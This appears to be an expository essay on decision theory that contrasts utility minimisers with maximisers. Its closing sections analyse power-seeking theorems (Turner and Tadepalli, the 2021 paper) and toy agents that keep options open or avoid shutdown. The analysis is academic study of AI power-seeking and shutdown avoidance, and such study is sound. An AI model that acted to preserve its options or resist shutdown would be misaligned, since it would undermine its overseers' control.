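Asha is more likely than Ben to deliver on time, and more likely to deliver at all. Lottery A first-order stochastically dominates lottery B if A is at least as likely as B to yield x or more for every level x, and more likely for some x.

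To see why a minimiser always picks the dominated lottery, list the possible utilities from lowest to highest as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. Expected utility is then

EU = u₁ + Σ P(U ≥ uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), with i running from 2 to n.

A lottery's expected utility is u₁, the lowest utility on the scale, plus each further step up the scale multiplied by the chance of getting at least that far. For Asha the sum is 0 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, and for Ben it is 0 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.5. If one lottery dominates another, each probability in its sum is at least as large as the corresponding probability in the other's, and at least one is larger. Since all the steps are positive, the dominating lottery has the higher expected utility, and the minimiser takes the other one. On a longer menu, it never picks a lottery that dominates another on the menu.

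The argument depends only on the order of the outcomes. When one money lottery dominates another, every minimiser whose U rises with money will therefore take the dominated one, whether its U is concave or convex. Attitudes to risk matter only when neither lottery dominates. In the earlier example, neither did, because the sure £100 gives the better chance of having at least £100 and the coin toss gives the better chance of having at least £150.

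Choosing Ben doesn't violate independence, the condition on mixtures, because a preference order that satisfies independence still satisfies it when reversed. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the parcel goes by van, worth 5, or with the dispatcher's chosen courier. The mixture is worth 5.75 with Asha and 5.25 with Ben, so the minimiser still chooses Ben. The minimiser also respects dominance by its own ranking, since Ben dominates Asha on the scale −U. Whether anyone could exploit such an agent for a sure loss is a separate question.

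### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. The matching result for a minimiser is that free evidence cannot raise the expected utility of what it goes on to choose.

The proof takes a few lines. Write U(a, s) for the utility of action a in state s. If the agent learns the state before acting, it gets min over a of U(a, s). Now fix any one action b. In every state, the minimum is no higher than U(b, s), so its average over the states is no higher than the average of U(b, s). This holds for every b, including the action that the minimiser would have taken without the information. Hence

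E[min U(a, s)] ≤ min E[U(a, s)].

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) also fixes an arbitrary action to prove the maximiser's version, in which the inequality is reversed. Both proofs also cover partial information if U(a, s) is replaced by the expected utility of action a given what the agent has learned.

Suppose the motorbike's 60% chance of success depends entirely on the weather. If the roads are clear, it arrives on time, and if they are icy, it crashes and the parcel is lost. The van is late either way.

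| Option | Clear (60%) | Icy (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Motorbike | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Without a forecast, the maximiser sends the motorbike and expects a utility of 6. With a perfect forecast, it sends the motorbike on clear days and the van on icy ones, and expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines the value of perfect information as the difference between these two figures, here 2. Without a forecast, the minimiser sends the van and expects 5. With one, it sends the van on clear days and the motorbike on icy ones, and expects 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3, which by its own standard is also a gain of 2.

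The two gains are equal whenever there are exactly two options. In each state, one agent gets the higher utility and the other gets the lower, so their combined expected utility is 5 + 6 = 11, with or without a forecast. The forecast raises the maximiser's expected utility from 6 to 8 and lowers the minimiser's from 5 to 3. If the forecast is right only 80% of the time, whatever the weather, the maximiser expects 7 and the minimiser 4, so the forecast is worth 1 to each.

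A third option can make the forecast worth more to one agent than to the other, because information is worth nothing to an agent that already has an option it would choose in every state. If the dispatcher can also write the wrong address, the minimiser does so whatever the weather and gets 0, so the forecast is worth nothing to it but still worth 2 to the maximiser. If the third option is instead a colleague who always delivers on time, the maximiser has no use for the forecast and the minimiser still gains 2 from it.

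The agents also respond differently to a fee for the forecast. Suppose the fee lowers U by 1 whatever happens. The maximiser pays if the forecast is worth more than 1 to it. For the minimiser the fee is an extra benefit, so it buys the forecast even when the wrong address is an option and the forecast is no use to it. A gift that raised U would make the forecast less attractive to the minimiser. With only the van and the motorbike available, it would refuse a forecast that came with a gift raising U by more than 2.

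*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions for Good's theorem. The agent's action must not change the probabilities of the states, the agent must later act as it planned to, and its beliefs must meet some technical requirements. The theorem can also fail if other people react to the agent's search for information. None of these conditions depends on the sign of U, so a minimiser meets them exactly when a maximiser in the same situation does.

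### When attitude to risk is separate from utility

So far, the curvature of U alone has explained the minimiser's taste for gambling. *Risk and Tradeoffs* argues that this treats two kinds of caution as one. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values every dollar equally but would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Both prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss between $0 and $100, so under expected utility theory both must have a concave U.

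Buchak's alternative gives each agent a risk function r as well as a utility function. For a lottery that yields a high utility u₂ with probability p and otherwise a low utility u₁, the risk-weighted value is

V = u₁ + r(p) × (u₂ − u₁).

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls. If r(p) = p, V is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the chance of doing better than the minimum counts for less. Someone like Bob, whose utility equals dollars, would then value the toss between $0 and $100 at 0.5² × 100 = $25. Economists call theories of this kind rank-dependent, because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank from worst to best.

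Negating U reverses that ranking. The lottery now yields −u₁, the higher value, with probability 1 − p, and otherwise −u₂. For some risk function s, its value is

−u₂ + s(1 − p) × (u₂ − u₁).

A maximiser of this quantity will match a minimiser of V if the quantity equals −V, which is −u₁ − r(p) × (u₂ − u₁). Setting the two equal and cancelling gives s(1 − p) = 1 − r(p). With q = 1 − p, this is

s(q) = 1 − r(1 − q).

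The function s is the dual of r. With more than two outcomes, V has the same form as the step-by-step sum for expected utility, except that r(P(U ≥ uᵢ)) replaces P(U ≥ uᵢ). Under −U, the agent gains each step when U < uᵢ, which has probability 1 − P(U ≥ uᵢ). The dual weights that step by 1 − r(P(U ≥ uᵢ)), and adding up the steps gives −V as before. *Distortion Riskmetrics on General Spaces* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2020) states a more general version of this rule for a class of risk measures that banks and insurers use.

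If r(p) = p², the dual is 2p − p². At p = 0.5, r is 0.25 and its dual is 0.75, so a risk-averse function has a risk-seeking dual. Negating the utilities leaves the function unchanged only if it equals its own dual, as r(p) = p does.

A programmer who reversed the sign of U but left r unchanged would therefore get a different agent. Suppose the dispatcher must choose between the van, worth 5, and the motorbike, which has a 60% chance of 10, and that r(p) = p².

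| Agent | Van | Motorbike | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises V of U, with r | 5 | 3.6 | Van |
| Minimises V of U, with r | 5 | 3.6 | Motorbike |
| Maximises V of −U, with r | −5 | −8.4 | Van |
| Maximises V of −U, with the dual of r | −5 | −3.6 | Motorbike |

The cautious dispatcher sends the van whether she likes or dislikes successful deliveries, because in both cases the van removes the risk.

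Rank-dependent theories can also use both functions in a single agent. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) proves that when an agent measures outcomes as gains and losses from zero, one function weights the chances of loss and its dual weights the chances of gain. Negating U turns gains into losses, so the two functions must swap.

Maximin is an extreme case in which r(p) = 0 unless p = 1, so only the worst outcome counts. Its dual equals 1 unless p = 0, so only the best outcome counts. Minimising the worst outcome under U is therefore the same as maximising the best outcome under −U. An agent that does this wants disaster to be possible but doesn't care how likely it is, so it is indifferent between the motorbike, which loses the parcel 40% of the time, and the wrong address, which always loses it. A maximin agent given −U chooses the wrong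 address, because only that option rules out a delivery.

Minimisers of V need not obey independence. As Buchak points out, a risk function that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can produce the Allais preferences. Suppose r(p) = p², and the utilities are 0 for nothing, 10 for $2,400 and 11 for $2,500. The sure $2,400 is then worth 10, against 9.91 for the lottery with a 1% chance of nothing. The 33% chance of $2,500 is worth 1.20, against 1.16 for the 34% chance of $2,400. A minimiser of V therefore chooses the lottery over the sure $2,400, and the 34% chance of $2,400 over the 33% chance of $2,500, which no minimiser of expected utility would do.

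### When the probabilities are uncertain

An agent may also be unsure of the probabilities. An agent following Γ-maximin, a common cautious rule, calculates each option's expected utility under every probability estimate that the evidence allows, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. An agent following Γ-maximax picks the option whose highest expected utility is highest.

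Negation swaps the two. For each estimate P, the expectation of −U is minus the expectation of U. The estimate that makes one smallest makes the other largest, so

min over P of E[U] = −max over P of E[−U].

The worst-case expectation of U is the negative of the best-case expectation of −U, so an agent that picks the option with the lowest worst-case expectation of U also picks the one with the highest best-case expectation of −U. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) explains this identity in terms of prices, since buying a gamble for s is the same transaction as selling its negation for −s.

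Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. An agent can choose one of six gambles, with these payoffs in utility and the expectations that follow from them:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Lowest expectation | Highest expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
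| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Troffaes reports that Γ-maximin picks gamble 5 and Γ-maximax picks gamble 2. An agent that minimises the worst-case expectation picks gamble 6, where that expectation is 0.93, and so does a Γ-maximax agent with −U. A Γ-maximin agent with −U picks gamble 4. It prefers low scores, so it guards against the estimate that gives the highest score. Those highest scores are in the last column, and gamble 4 has the lowest of them.

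The Ellsberg problem distinguishes an agent's wish for a low score from its attitude to unknown probabilities. A third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with the known chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that Γ-maximin produces these choices. If the prize is worth 1, the worst-case expected value is 1/3 for red against 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" against 1/3 for "red or yellow".

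An agent that minimises those values reverses both choices, preferring the bets with unknown chances. If only the sign of the prize is reversed, a Γ-maximin agent wants to lose but still bets on red and on "black or yellow". It does so because its worst case is the highest possible chance of winning, which is 1/3 with red and 2/3 with black, and 2/3 with "black or yellow" and 1 with "red or yellow". An observer therefore cannot tell from these bets whether a cautious agent is trying to win or to lose.

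Free information can harm such agents, whether they minimise or maximise. One reason is dilation, in which learning something widens the range of possible probabilities. Suppose an agent can choose between 4 for certain and a bet that pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. The bet has an expected value of 5, so a Γ-maximin agent takes it, while an agent that minimises the worst-case expectation takes the 4.

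Before the agents choose, someone tosses the fair coin and a second coin of completely unknown bias, and tells them only whether the two landed the same way. If the coins match, the chance that the fair coin landed heads equals the unknown coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they don't match, the chance is just as uncertain. Either way, the bet's worst-case value drops to 0, so the Γ-maximin agent switches to the sure 4 and the minimiser switches to the bet. Each agent could have predicted its switch, since either message would cause it. Judged beforehand, the minimiser has moved from an option worth 4 to one worth 5, and the Γ-maximin agent has moved from 5 to 4, so each is worse off by its own standard.

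The harm disappears if the agents choose a complete plan in advance and keep to it, which is how Iskandar sets up the problem. Ignoring the message is one of the available plans, so free information can't make the best plan worse. But it can be worth different amounts to the two agents, even with only two options. The Γ-maximin agent can do no better than always taking the bet, so the message is worth nothing to it. The minimiser can plan to take the bet if the coins match and the 4 if they don't. In this plan's worst case, the unknown coin always lands tails, so the bet never pays when the coins match and the expected utility is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. The message therefore lowers the minimiser's figure from 4 to 2.

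## What changes as the set of options grows?

When the dispatcher has more ways to send a parcel, a maximiser's result never gets worse by U and a minimiser's never gets better. If the only options are the van (U = 5) and the motorbike (U = 6), the maximiser gets 6 and the minimiser gets 5. Adding the option of sending the parcel to the wrong address (U = 0) leaves the maximiser at 6 and lowers the minimiser to 0. Adding a colleague who always delivers on time (U = 10) instead raises the maximiser to 10 and leaves the minimiser at 5.

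In general, if menu N contains everything on menu M, the worst option on M is still available on N, so

min over N of EU ≤ min over M of EU.

The same reasoning gives max over N ≥ max over M. A free extra option therefore never hurts a minimiser by its own standard, and anyone who wants U to be high has a reason to keep its menu short. (Many decision rules lean towards larger sets of options under most utility functions, as Turner and Tadepalli show for certain settings.)

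### How far the extremes move

Suppose the utilities of n options are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. One option is worth more than x with probability 1 − x, so all n are worth more than x with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Integrating this over x gives the expected minimum:

∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ dx = 1/(n + 1).

By symmetry the expected maximum is n/(n + 1). The table compares this with an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which produces many low values and a few very high ones.

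| Options | Uniform, lowest | Uniform, highest | Exponential, lowest | Exponential, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.83 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.18 |

In the uniform case, the first eight extra options lower the expected minimum by 0.40 and the next ninety lower it by only 0.09. This is partly because a new option changes the minimiser's choice only if it is worse than all the existing ones. If options are drawn independently from any continuous distribution, each of n + 1 options is equally likely to be the worst, so the newest is the worst with probability 1/(n + 1). This probability is 10% for the tenth option and 1% for the hundredth.

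The exponential figures follow from a fact about light bulbs. Suppose n bulbs each last a year on average, and a bulb that has burned for a while is no likelier to fail than a new one. The first failure comes after 1/n years on average. The n − 1 survivors are as good as new, so the second comes 1/(n − 1) years later, and the last bulb fails after

1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/2 + 1

years. The minimum has a floor at 0 and soon gets close to it, while the maximum has no ceiling and keeps growing. So the extra ninety options are worth about 0.1 to the minimiser and 2.3 to the maximiser. If each option is instead worth 10 minus such a draw, the advantage passes to the minimiser. With 99 options it expects to reach 4.82, far below the average of 9, while the maximiser is stuck just under 10.

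Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the minimiser's expected result is as far below the average as the maximiser's is above it. Michelen (2019) notes in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* that the expected maximum of n normal draws appears to have no exact formula for general n. For large n, it grows very slowly, approximately as √(2 ln n) standard deviations. In *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, Cook (2026) gives the average gap between the highest and lowest draw as 3.078 standard deviations for ten draws and 5.015 for a hundred. Half of each gap, about 1.54 and 2.51, is the expected distance from the average to either extreme. The formula √(2 ln n) overestimates these distances, giving 2.15 and 3.03. The formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density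 function*, fits better, giving 2.50 for a hundred options and 4.87 for a million. If utilities average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, a minimiser can expect a utility of about 35 with ten options, 25 with a hundred and 1 with a million.

The simple formula is still useful as a limit, because it holds even when the options' utilities depend on one another. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof for normal variables Xᵢ with average 0 and standard deviation at most σ. For any positive δ, exp(δ max Xᵢ) is no larger than the sum of all the exp(δXᵢ), and each term of that sum averages at most exp(σ²δ²/2). Jensen's inequality then gives

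δ E[max Xᵢ] ≤ ln n + σ²δ²/2.

Dividing by δ and setting δ = √(2 ln n)/σ turns the right-hand side into σ√(2 ln n). Since −Xᵢ is also normal, the minimiser's expected result is at most this far below the average.

A larger set of options helps either agent less when the options are similar. Ten vans stuck in the same traffic jam are hardly better than one. Suppose a shared factor accounts for three quarters of the variance of every option's utility. That factor moves all the options together, and each varies independently by only half a standard deviation, so the worst of a hundred is expected to be 1.25 standard deviations below the average instead of 2.51. According to *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), independent normal draws give the largest expected maximum for large menus.

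### Consistency across menus

An agent's choice may change when its menu grows, but economists usually expect the changes to follow certain rules. The economist Amartya Sen labelled the first two rules below α and γ. If several options tie, the agent counts as choosing all of them.

- Contraction consistency (α): an agent that chooses x from a menu also chooses x from any smaller menu that still contains it.
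- Expansion consistency (γ): an agent that chooses x from each of two menus also chooses x from the two menus combined.
- The weak axiom of revealed preference: if an agent chooses x when y is available, it never chooses y from a menu containing x without choosing x as well.

A minimiser satisfies all three. If x has the lowest expected utility on a menu, it also has the lowest on any part of that menu that includes it. If x has the lowest on each of two menus, it has the lowest on the combined menu. For the weak axiom, suppose the minimiser chooses x when y is available, so EU(x) ≤ EU(y). If it chooses y from a second menu that also includes x, nothing on that menu has lower expected utility than y. Nothing there can then have lower expected utility than x, so the minimiser chooses x too.

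Replacing ≤ with ≥ gives the proof for a maximiser. The proof requires only that each option has a number that stays the same from menu to menu, so it also covers agents that minimise a risk-weighted value or a worst-case expectation.

Sen proved that α and γ together hold exactly when some preference relation between pairs of options explains the choices (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009, *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*). But that relation need not be transitive. An agent could be indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, yet prefer x to z. The weak axiom rules this out because it ensures that the preferences are complete and transitive (Schenone, 2023, *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*). A minimiser's ranking is U's ranking reversed.

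When there are no ties, a new option can therefore change the minimiser's choice only by becoming the choice itself. Adding the wrong address as an option can make the minimiser choose it over the van, but can't make the minimiser switch from the van to the motorbike.

### Second-best and median choosers

Other agents with a clear ranking do break these rules. For example, a dispatcher might always choose the second-best option for a parcel. From the motorbike (6), the van (5) and the wrong address (0), she picks the van. If the motorbike breaks down, the van becomes the best option left, so she picks the wrong address. This violates contraction consistency, because she no longer chooses the van although it is still available. She also violates expansion consistency, because she picks the wrong address over the van and over the motorbike when offered each pair, but not when offered all three.

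An agent who picks the second-best option behaves exactly like a minimiser when there are only two options, because the second-best is then also the worst. As the number of options grows, she behaves more and more like a maximiser. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, her expected utility with n options is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.33 with two options, 0.80 with nine and 0.98 with ninety-nine. An observer who had only seen her choose between two options would badly misjudge how she chooses among many.

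Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, worked out which conditions describe an agent that takes the second largest item, or the largest ones if several tie. Xu (2007), in *Norm-Constrained Choices*, models a similar agent as first rejecting the best option out of modesty, then taking the best of the rest. If there is only one option, Xu's agent takes nothing. Such an agent still obeys a limited form of contraction consistency, in that removing options it didn't choose doesn't change its choice as long as the best option remains. But Xu also needs a condition that reverses expansion consistency, under which an option that is chosen over y and over z in pairs must be rejected when all three are available. Banerjee (2022), in *Characterization of a second-best rationalizable choice function with full domain*, argues that the usual consistency conditions are not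 enough to analyse patterns like these.

Gaertner and Xu (1999), in *On rationalizability of choice functions*, found that an agent that picks the median option also violates most of the standard conditions on how choices should change as menus shrink or grow. When the number of options is even, their agent accepts both middle options, whereas the agent in Xu's later paper takes the lower one. Removing the best and worst options together doesn't change the second agent's choice, but removing only one of them can. Extra options do little for a median chooser. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1 and the number of options is odd, its expected utility is 0.5 however many options there are.

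A minimiser also chooses by position in the ranking, always taking the option in last place. That option stays last when other options are deleted from the menu, whereas the second-best option becomes first when the top option is deleted.

### The last apple on the table

In Sen's best-known example, a polite dinner guest takes nothing when one apple remains in the basket, because she doesn't want to take the last one. If there were two, she would take one. Adding a second apple therefore leads her to choose the first, or one just like it, over nothing. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, point out that this violates contraction consistency and the weak axiom of revealed preference.

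The guest's ranking changes with the menu: she ranks taking an apple above taking nothing on one menu and below it on the other. The minimiser described so far also chooses differently as the menu changes, but its ranking stays the same. Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* quotes Sen's point that "for each menu there is a clear and cogent ordering", so the guest is still maximising.

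A minimiser's choices can depend on the menu in the same sense if U does. Suppose the guest gets utility 0 from taking nothing, 1 from taking an apple when another remains, and −1 from taking the last apple, which is embarrassing. She declines the last apple but takes one when there are two. An agent that minimises her utility takes the last apple but takes nothing when there are two. Both agents violate contraction consistency. Adding the second apple also raises the utility that the minimiser reaches from −1 to 0. Extra options cannot raise this minimum if the values of the existing options stay fixed, but here the second apple makes taking the first more valuable.

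A menu can also give an agent information about its options. In another of Sen's examples, a man would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. Suppose tea in a respectable house is worth 2 to him, staying at home 1 and tea in a house with cocaine 0. If he at first sees a 10% chance that the house has cocaine, tea has an expected value of 1.8. After the offer it is worth 0, so a maximiser stays at home and gets 1. The larger menu has left him with less than the 1.8 he expected, even though he has lost no option, because he has learned that tea there is worse than he thought.

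One repair is to describe the options more fully. If "take an apple" and "take the last apple" are different options, the larger menu no longer contains the smaller one, and the guest's two choices don't conflict. Bossert and Suzumura instead keep the options as they are and add a norm, which lists the options an agent may not choose from each menu. The agent then takes the best of what the norm permits. Either repair can fit any behaviour if nothing limits its use. If every detail of the menu goes into the description of an option, no two menus share an option and no choices can conflict. Similarly, a norm could forbid everything the agent didn't choose. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no limits on what a norm may forbid, although they say they aren't recommending arbitrary norms. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that consistency can't be judged without something outside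 the choices, such as the person's values.

### Selectivity in bits

Utility shows how far an agent got, but its units are arbitrary. A different measure counts how few options would have suited the agent at least as well. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, takes the share of possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, and converts this into bits:

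bits = log₂(1 / share).

Each bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as high as the one reached. In the example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second-best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as high.

In a menu of n options without ties, the maximiser's choice is the only option at least as high as itself, and the minimiser's choice is the only option at least as low as itself. The share is 1/n in each case, so each agent scores log₂ n bits, which is 1.6 for three options, 3.2 for nine and 6.6 for ninety-nine. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, picking the worst move takes 5 bits of selection, as does picking the best. An agent that picks the second-best option always scores one bit less, counting from the top.

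We first have to choose whether to count the options at least as good as the agent's choice or those at least as bad. If we count those at least as good by U's ranking, every option qualifies, so the minimiser's choice scores 0 bits.

The scores can differ when some options are more likely than others by default. In that case, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the share of outcomes with their default probability. Suppose, as before, that human dispatchers send the van 60% of the time and the motorbike 39%, and write the wrong address 1% of the time. With these defaults, the minimiser's wrong address scores 6.6 bits and the maximiser's motorbike only 1.4. A maximiser of −U would still score 6.6 bits, like the minimiser of U.

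Bits depend only on rank, so they miss the lopsidedness of the exponential example. With 99 options both agents score 6.6 bits, but the minimiser ends up about 1 below the average and the maximiser about 4 above it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for utility by measuring every outcome upwards from the worst one and computing the fraction of the total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For the dispatcher's three options, weighted equally, the maximiser's fraction is 6/11, or 0.87 bits. For the minimiser we measure downwards from the best option, and the fraction is 6/7, or 0.22 bits. The minimiser therefore gets the lower score even though it moved further from the average. The post rejects this measure for a different reason: adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with probability 0 can push the score arbitrarily close to zero.

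Bits also don't measure effort. A commenter on the post imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The first scores vastly more bits, though both are equally easy to press. Similarly, among all routes across a map that never repeat a junction, the longest and the shortest score the same number of bits, though the longest is far harder to find.

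## Do minimisers also keep their options open and seek power?

Free extra options never hurt a minimiser or a maximiser by its own standard. An agent that acts more than once can often influence which options it has next, for example by staying alive or saving its money. Both kinds of agent therefore seem to have a reason to keep their options open. Turner and Tadepalli proved a version of this for many choice rules, including minimisation. Their result concerns most utility functions, though, and a minimiser and a maximiser of the same function often do opposite things.

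### Pac-Man with six utility functions

In Turner and Tadepalli's simplified Pac-Man, the player can go left into a ghost and die, or go right, survive and then eat either an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

| Apple | Cherry | Ghost | Maximiser | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Apple | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Apple | Cherry |
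| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Ghost |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Ghost | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Ghost | Apple |

The maximiser and the minimiser each survive in four of the six rows. Both survive in the two rows where the ghost is worth 5, and exactly one survives in each of the other four. They never both die, because the ghost would have to be both the best and the worst outcome.

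Suppose instead that there are n outcomes with different utilities, and that only one of them is death. Death has the highest utility in 1/n of the possible assignments, where the maximiser chooses it, and the lowest in another 1/n, where the minimiser does. Each agent therefore survives in (n − 1)/n of the assignments, and both survive in (n − 2)/n. With ten outcomes, each agent survives in 90% of cases and both survive in 80%. With a hundred, the figures are 99% and 98%. The more outcomes there are that require survival, the less often the two agents disagree about whether to stay alive, although they still disagree about which outcome to pursue.

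### The counting argument

The six rows form an orbit, the set of all functions obtained by assigning the same numbers to the outcomes in every possible order. Let A and B be two sets of options, such as dying and surviving. Under Turner and Tadepalli's definition, an agent tends to choose B over A by a factor of n if, in every orbit, at least n times as many functions make B more likely to be chosen than A as do the reverse. Functions that make the two equally likely are not counted.

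Such a tendency arises when a choice rule is retargetable, meaning that rearranging the utilities can redirect it from A to B. More exactly, there must be n rearrangements that each turn any utility function favouring A into one favouring B, and no two of them may ever produce the same function. Suppose 50 functions in an orbit favour A. Each rearrangement turns them into 50 functions that favour B, and the n groups of 50 don't overlap, so at least 50n functions in the orbit favour B. An agent that always steers into the ghost, whatever the utilities, is not retargetable, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

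A rule can be retargetable just because B is bigger than A. B contains n copies of A if there are n swaps of outcomes that each turn A into a different part of B and leave the other copies unchanged. In Pac-Man, survival contains two copies of death, because one swap exchanges the ghost with the apple and another exchanges the ghost with the cherry.

Theorem A.13 in the paper covers every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options. If B contains n copies of A, and the swaps leave the menu as a whole unchanged, the agent tends to choose B over A by a factor of n. The proof starts from the fact that relabelling the outcomes in both the lotteries and the utility function changes no expected utility. Write p(X | u) for the probability that an agent with utility function u picks an option in X. For any swap φ,

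p(φX | φu) = p(X | u).

Suppose that u favours A, and let B₁ be the copy of A that the swap φ₁ produces. Then

p(B | φ₁u) ≥ p(B₁ | φ₁u) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(B₁ | u) = p(A | φ₁u).

So the rearranged function φ₁u favours B. We still need to show that two different swaps can't produce the same function. Suppose that φ₁u = φ₂v, where u and v both favour A. Since φ₂ leaves B₁ alone, B₁ is as likely under φ₂v as under v, and so less likely than A is under v. But B₁ is as likely under φ₁u as A is under u. So p(A | u) < p(A | v). The same argument with u and v exchanged gives p(A | v) < p(A | u), which is a contradiction.

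No step in the proof assumes that the agent prefers high utility, so the theorem also covers minimisers. Proposition A.11 lists them alongside maximisers, Boltzmann-rational agents, satisficers, quantilisers with a uniform base distribution, and agents that draw a few options at random and take the best. There is also a shorter proof for minimisers, because negating every function in the orbit of u gives the orbit of −u. In the Pac-Man table, adding 10 to the negated utilities makes the two orbits coincide, so the six minimisers are the same agents as the six maximisers, in a different order.

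The factor n can be large. If going right leads to 500 times as many outcomes as going left, it is better under at least 500 times as many functions as going left is. Turner and four colleagues conjectured this for maximisers in 2021, and the later paper proves it.

However, "most" allows for ties. A satisficer in Pac-Man that accepts anything worth at least 3 strictly favours survival in only two of the six rows and is equally likely to live or die in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli describe the satisficer as favouring survival in two thirds of cases, like the other rules in their table, but their figures give one third. The theorem still holds because no row favours death.

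Ties can also make the result weaker for a minimiser than for a maximiser. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, one of which is death, and that one of the ten is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The maximiser strictly prefers survival unless death is worth 1, which is nine cases out of ten. The minimiser strictly prefers survival only when death is worth 1. In the other nine cases, it is indifferent between death and eight ways of surviving. If it breaks ties at random, it dies in a ninth of those cases, or 10% of all cases, the same as the maximiser.

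### What "power" means in these theorems

The 2021 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out its definition before criticising the use that people make of it. An agent's power in a state s is

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where V\*(s) is the highest discounted total the agent can get from s, and E averages over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an amount per step.

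Suppose an agent can move from s to any of k states and must then stay there forever. If the states' rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the agent's power is the expected highest reward, which is k/(k + 1), the same as for a menu of k options. Each extra state lowers the reward a minimiser can expect by as much as it raises the reward a maximiser can expect, so both benefit from having more states within reach.

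An agent can have power in this sense without having power over anyone. For example, a hiker at a crossroads has more of it than one at a dead end. Thorstad points out that an agent could want it in order to save the whales or drink green tea.

Thorstad illustrates the 2021 result with an agent that can shut itself down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can't leave a room after entering. Each room has an entrance and two further states, but the agent can move more freely in the right one. Most reward functions make going right at least as good as going left, and going left at least as good as shutting down. One exception gives a reward of 3 per step for being shut down, 2 for the further states on the left, 1 for those on the right and 0 for the entrances. A maximiser of this function shuts itself down, while a minimiser goes right, where the rewards are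 lowest, and so ends up in the most powerful position available.

### When the minimiser gives up its options

In many games, a minimiser does the opposite of what a maximiser does. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for every step it lasts and nothing afterwards, and the discount factor is 0.9. Playing forever gives a total of 10 and ending the game after one step gives 1, so the maximiser keeps playing and the minimiser stops after one step. If the reward is −1 per step instead, the minimiser plays forever to reach −10, and the maximiser stops after one step with −1.

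This is consistent with the theorem, which is based on counting rearrangements of the rewards across all states, including death. In the 2021 model, death is a state with its own reward, like any other, and a dead agent stays there and receives that reward forever. If "playing" and "dead" are assigned two different rewards, death gets the higher one in half of the possible assignments. In a game that gives a positive reward for every step of play and nothing after death, death always has the lowest reward, so dying is optimal for every minimiser of such a reward function.

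The agents' behaviour also depends on the rewards after the game ends. Adding a constant to every outcome's utility never changes an agent's choice, but adding a constant to the reward for each step of the game can, because longer games include it more times. If we add 2 to the reward for each step of the costly game and leave the reward after the end at 0, each step is worth 1 instead of −1, and both agents reverse their behaviour. If the dead player also receives the extra 2 at every step, every policy gains the same total of 20 and neither agent changes its choice.

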